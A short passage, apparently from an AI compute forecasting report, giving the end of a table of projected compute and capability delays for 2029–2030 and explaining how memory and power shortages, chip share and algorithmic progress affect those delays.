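| End of 2029 | 866 million | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| End of 2030 | 2.0 billion | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

The memory shortage causes the longer delay for capabilities due by 2028, and the power shortage for those due later. Developers could shorten either delay by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In the power scenario, a developer whose share reached 1.5 times its trend level would shorten the delay by about ten months.

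The delays depend most on the assumption that algorithms slow down along with computing. If algorithms kept improving 3.5x a year in every scenario, the delay in reaching the 2030 capability would shrink to about six months in the memory scenario and eight in the power scenario.
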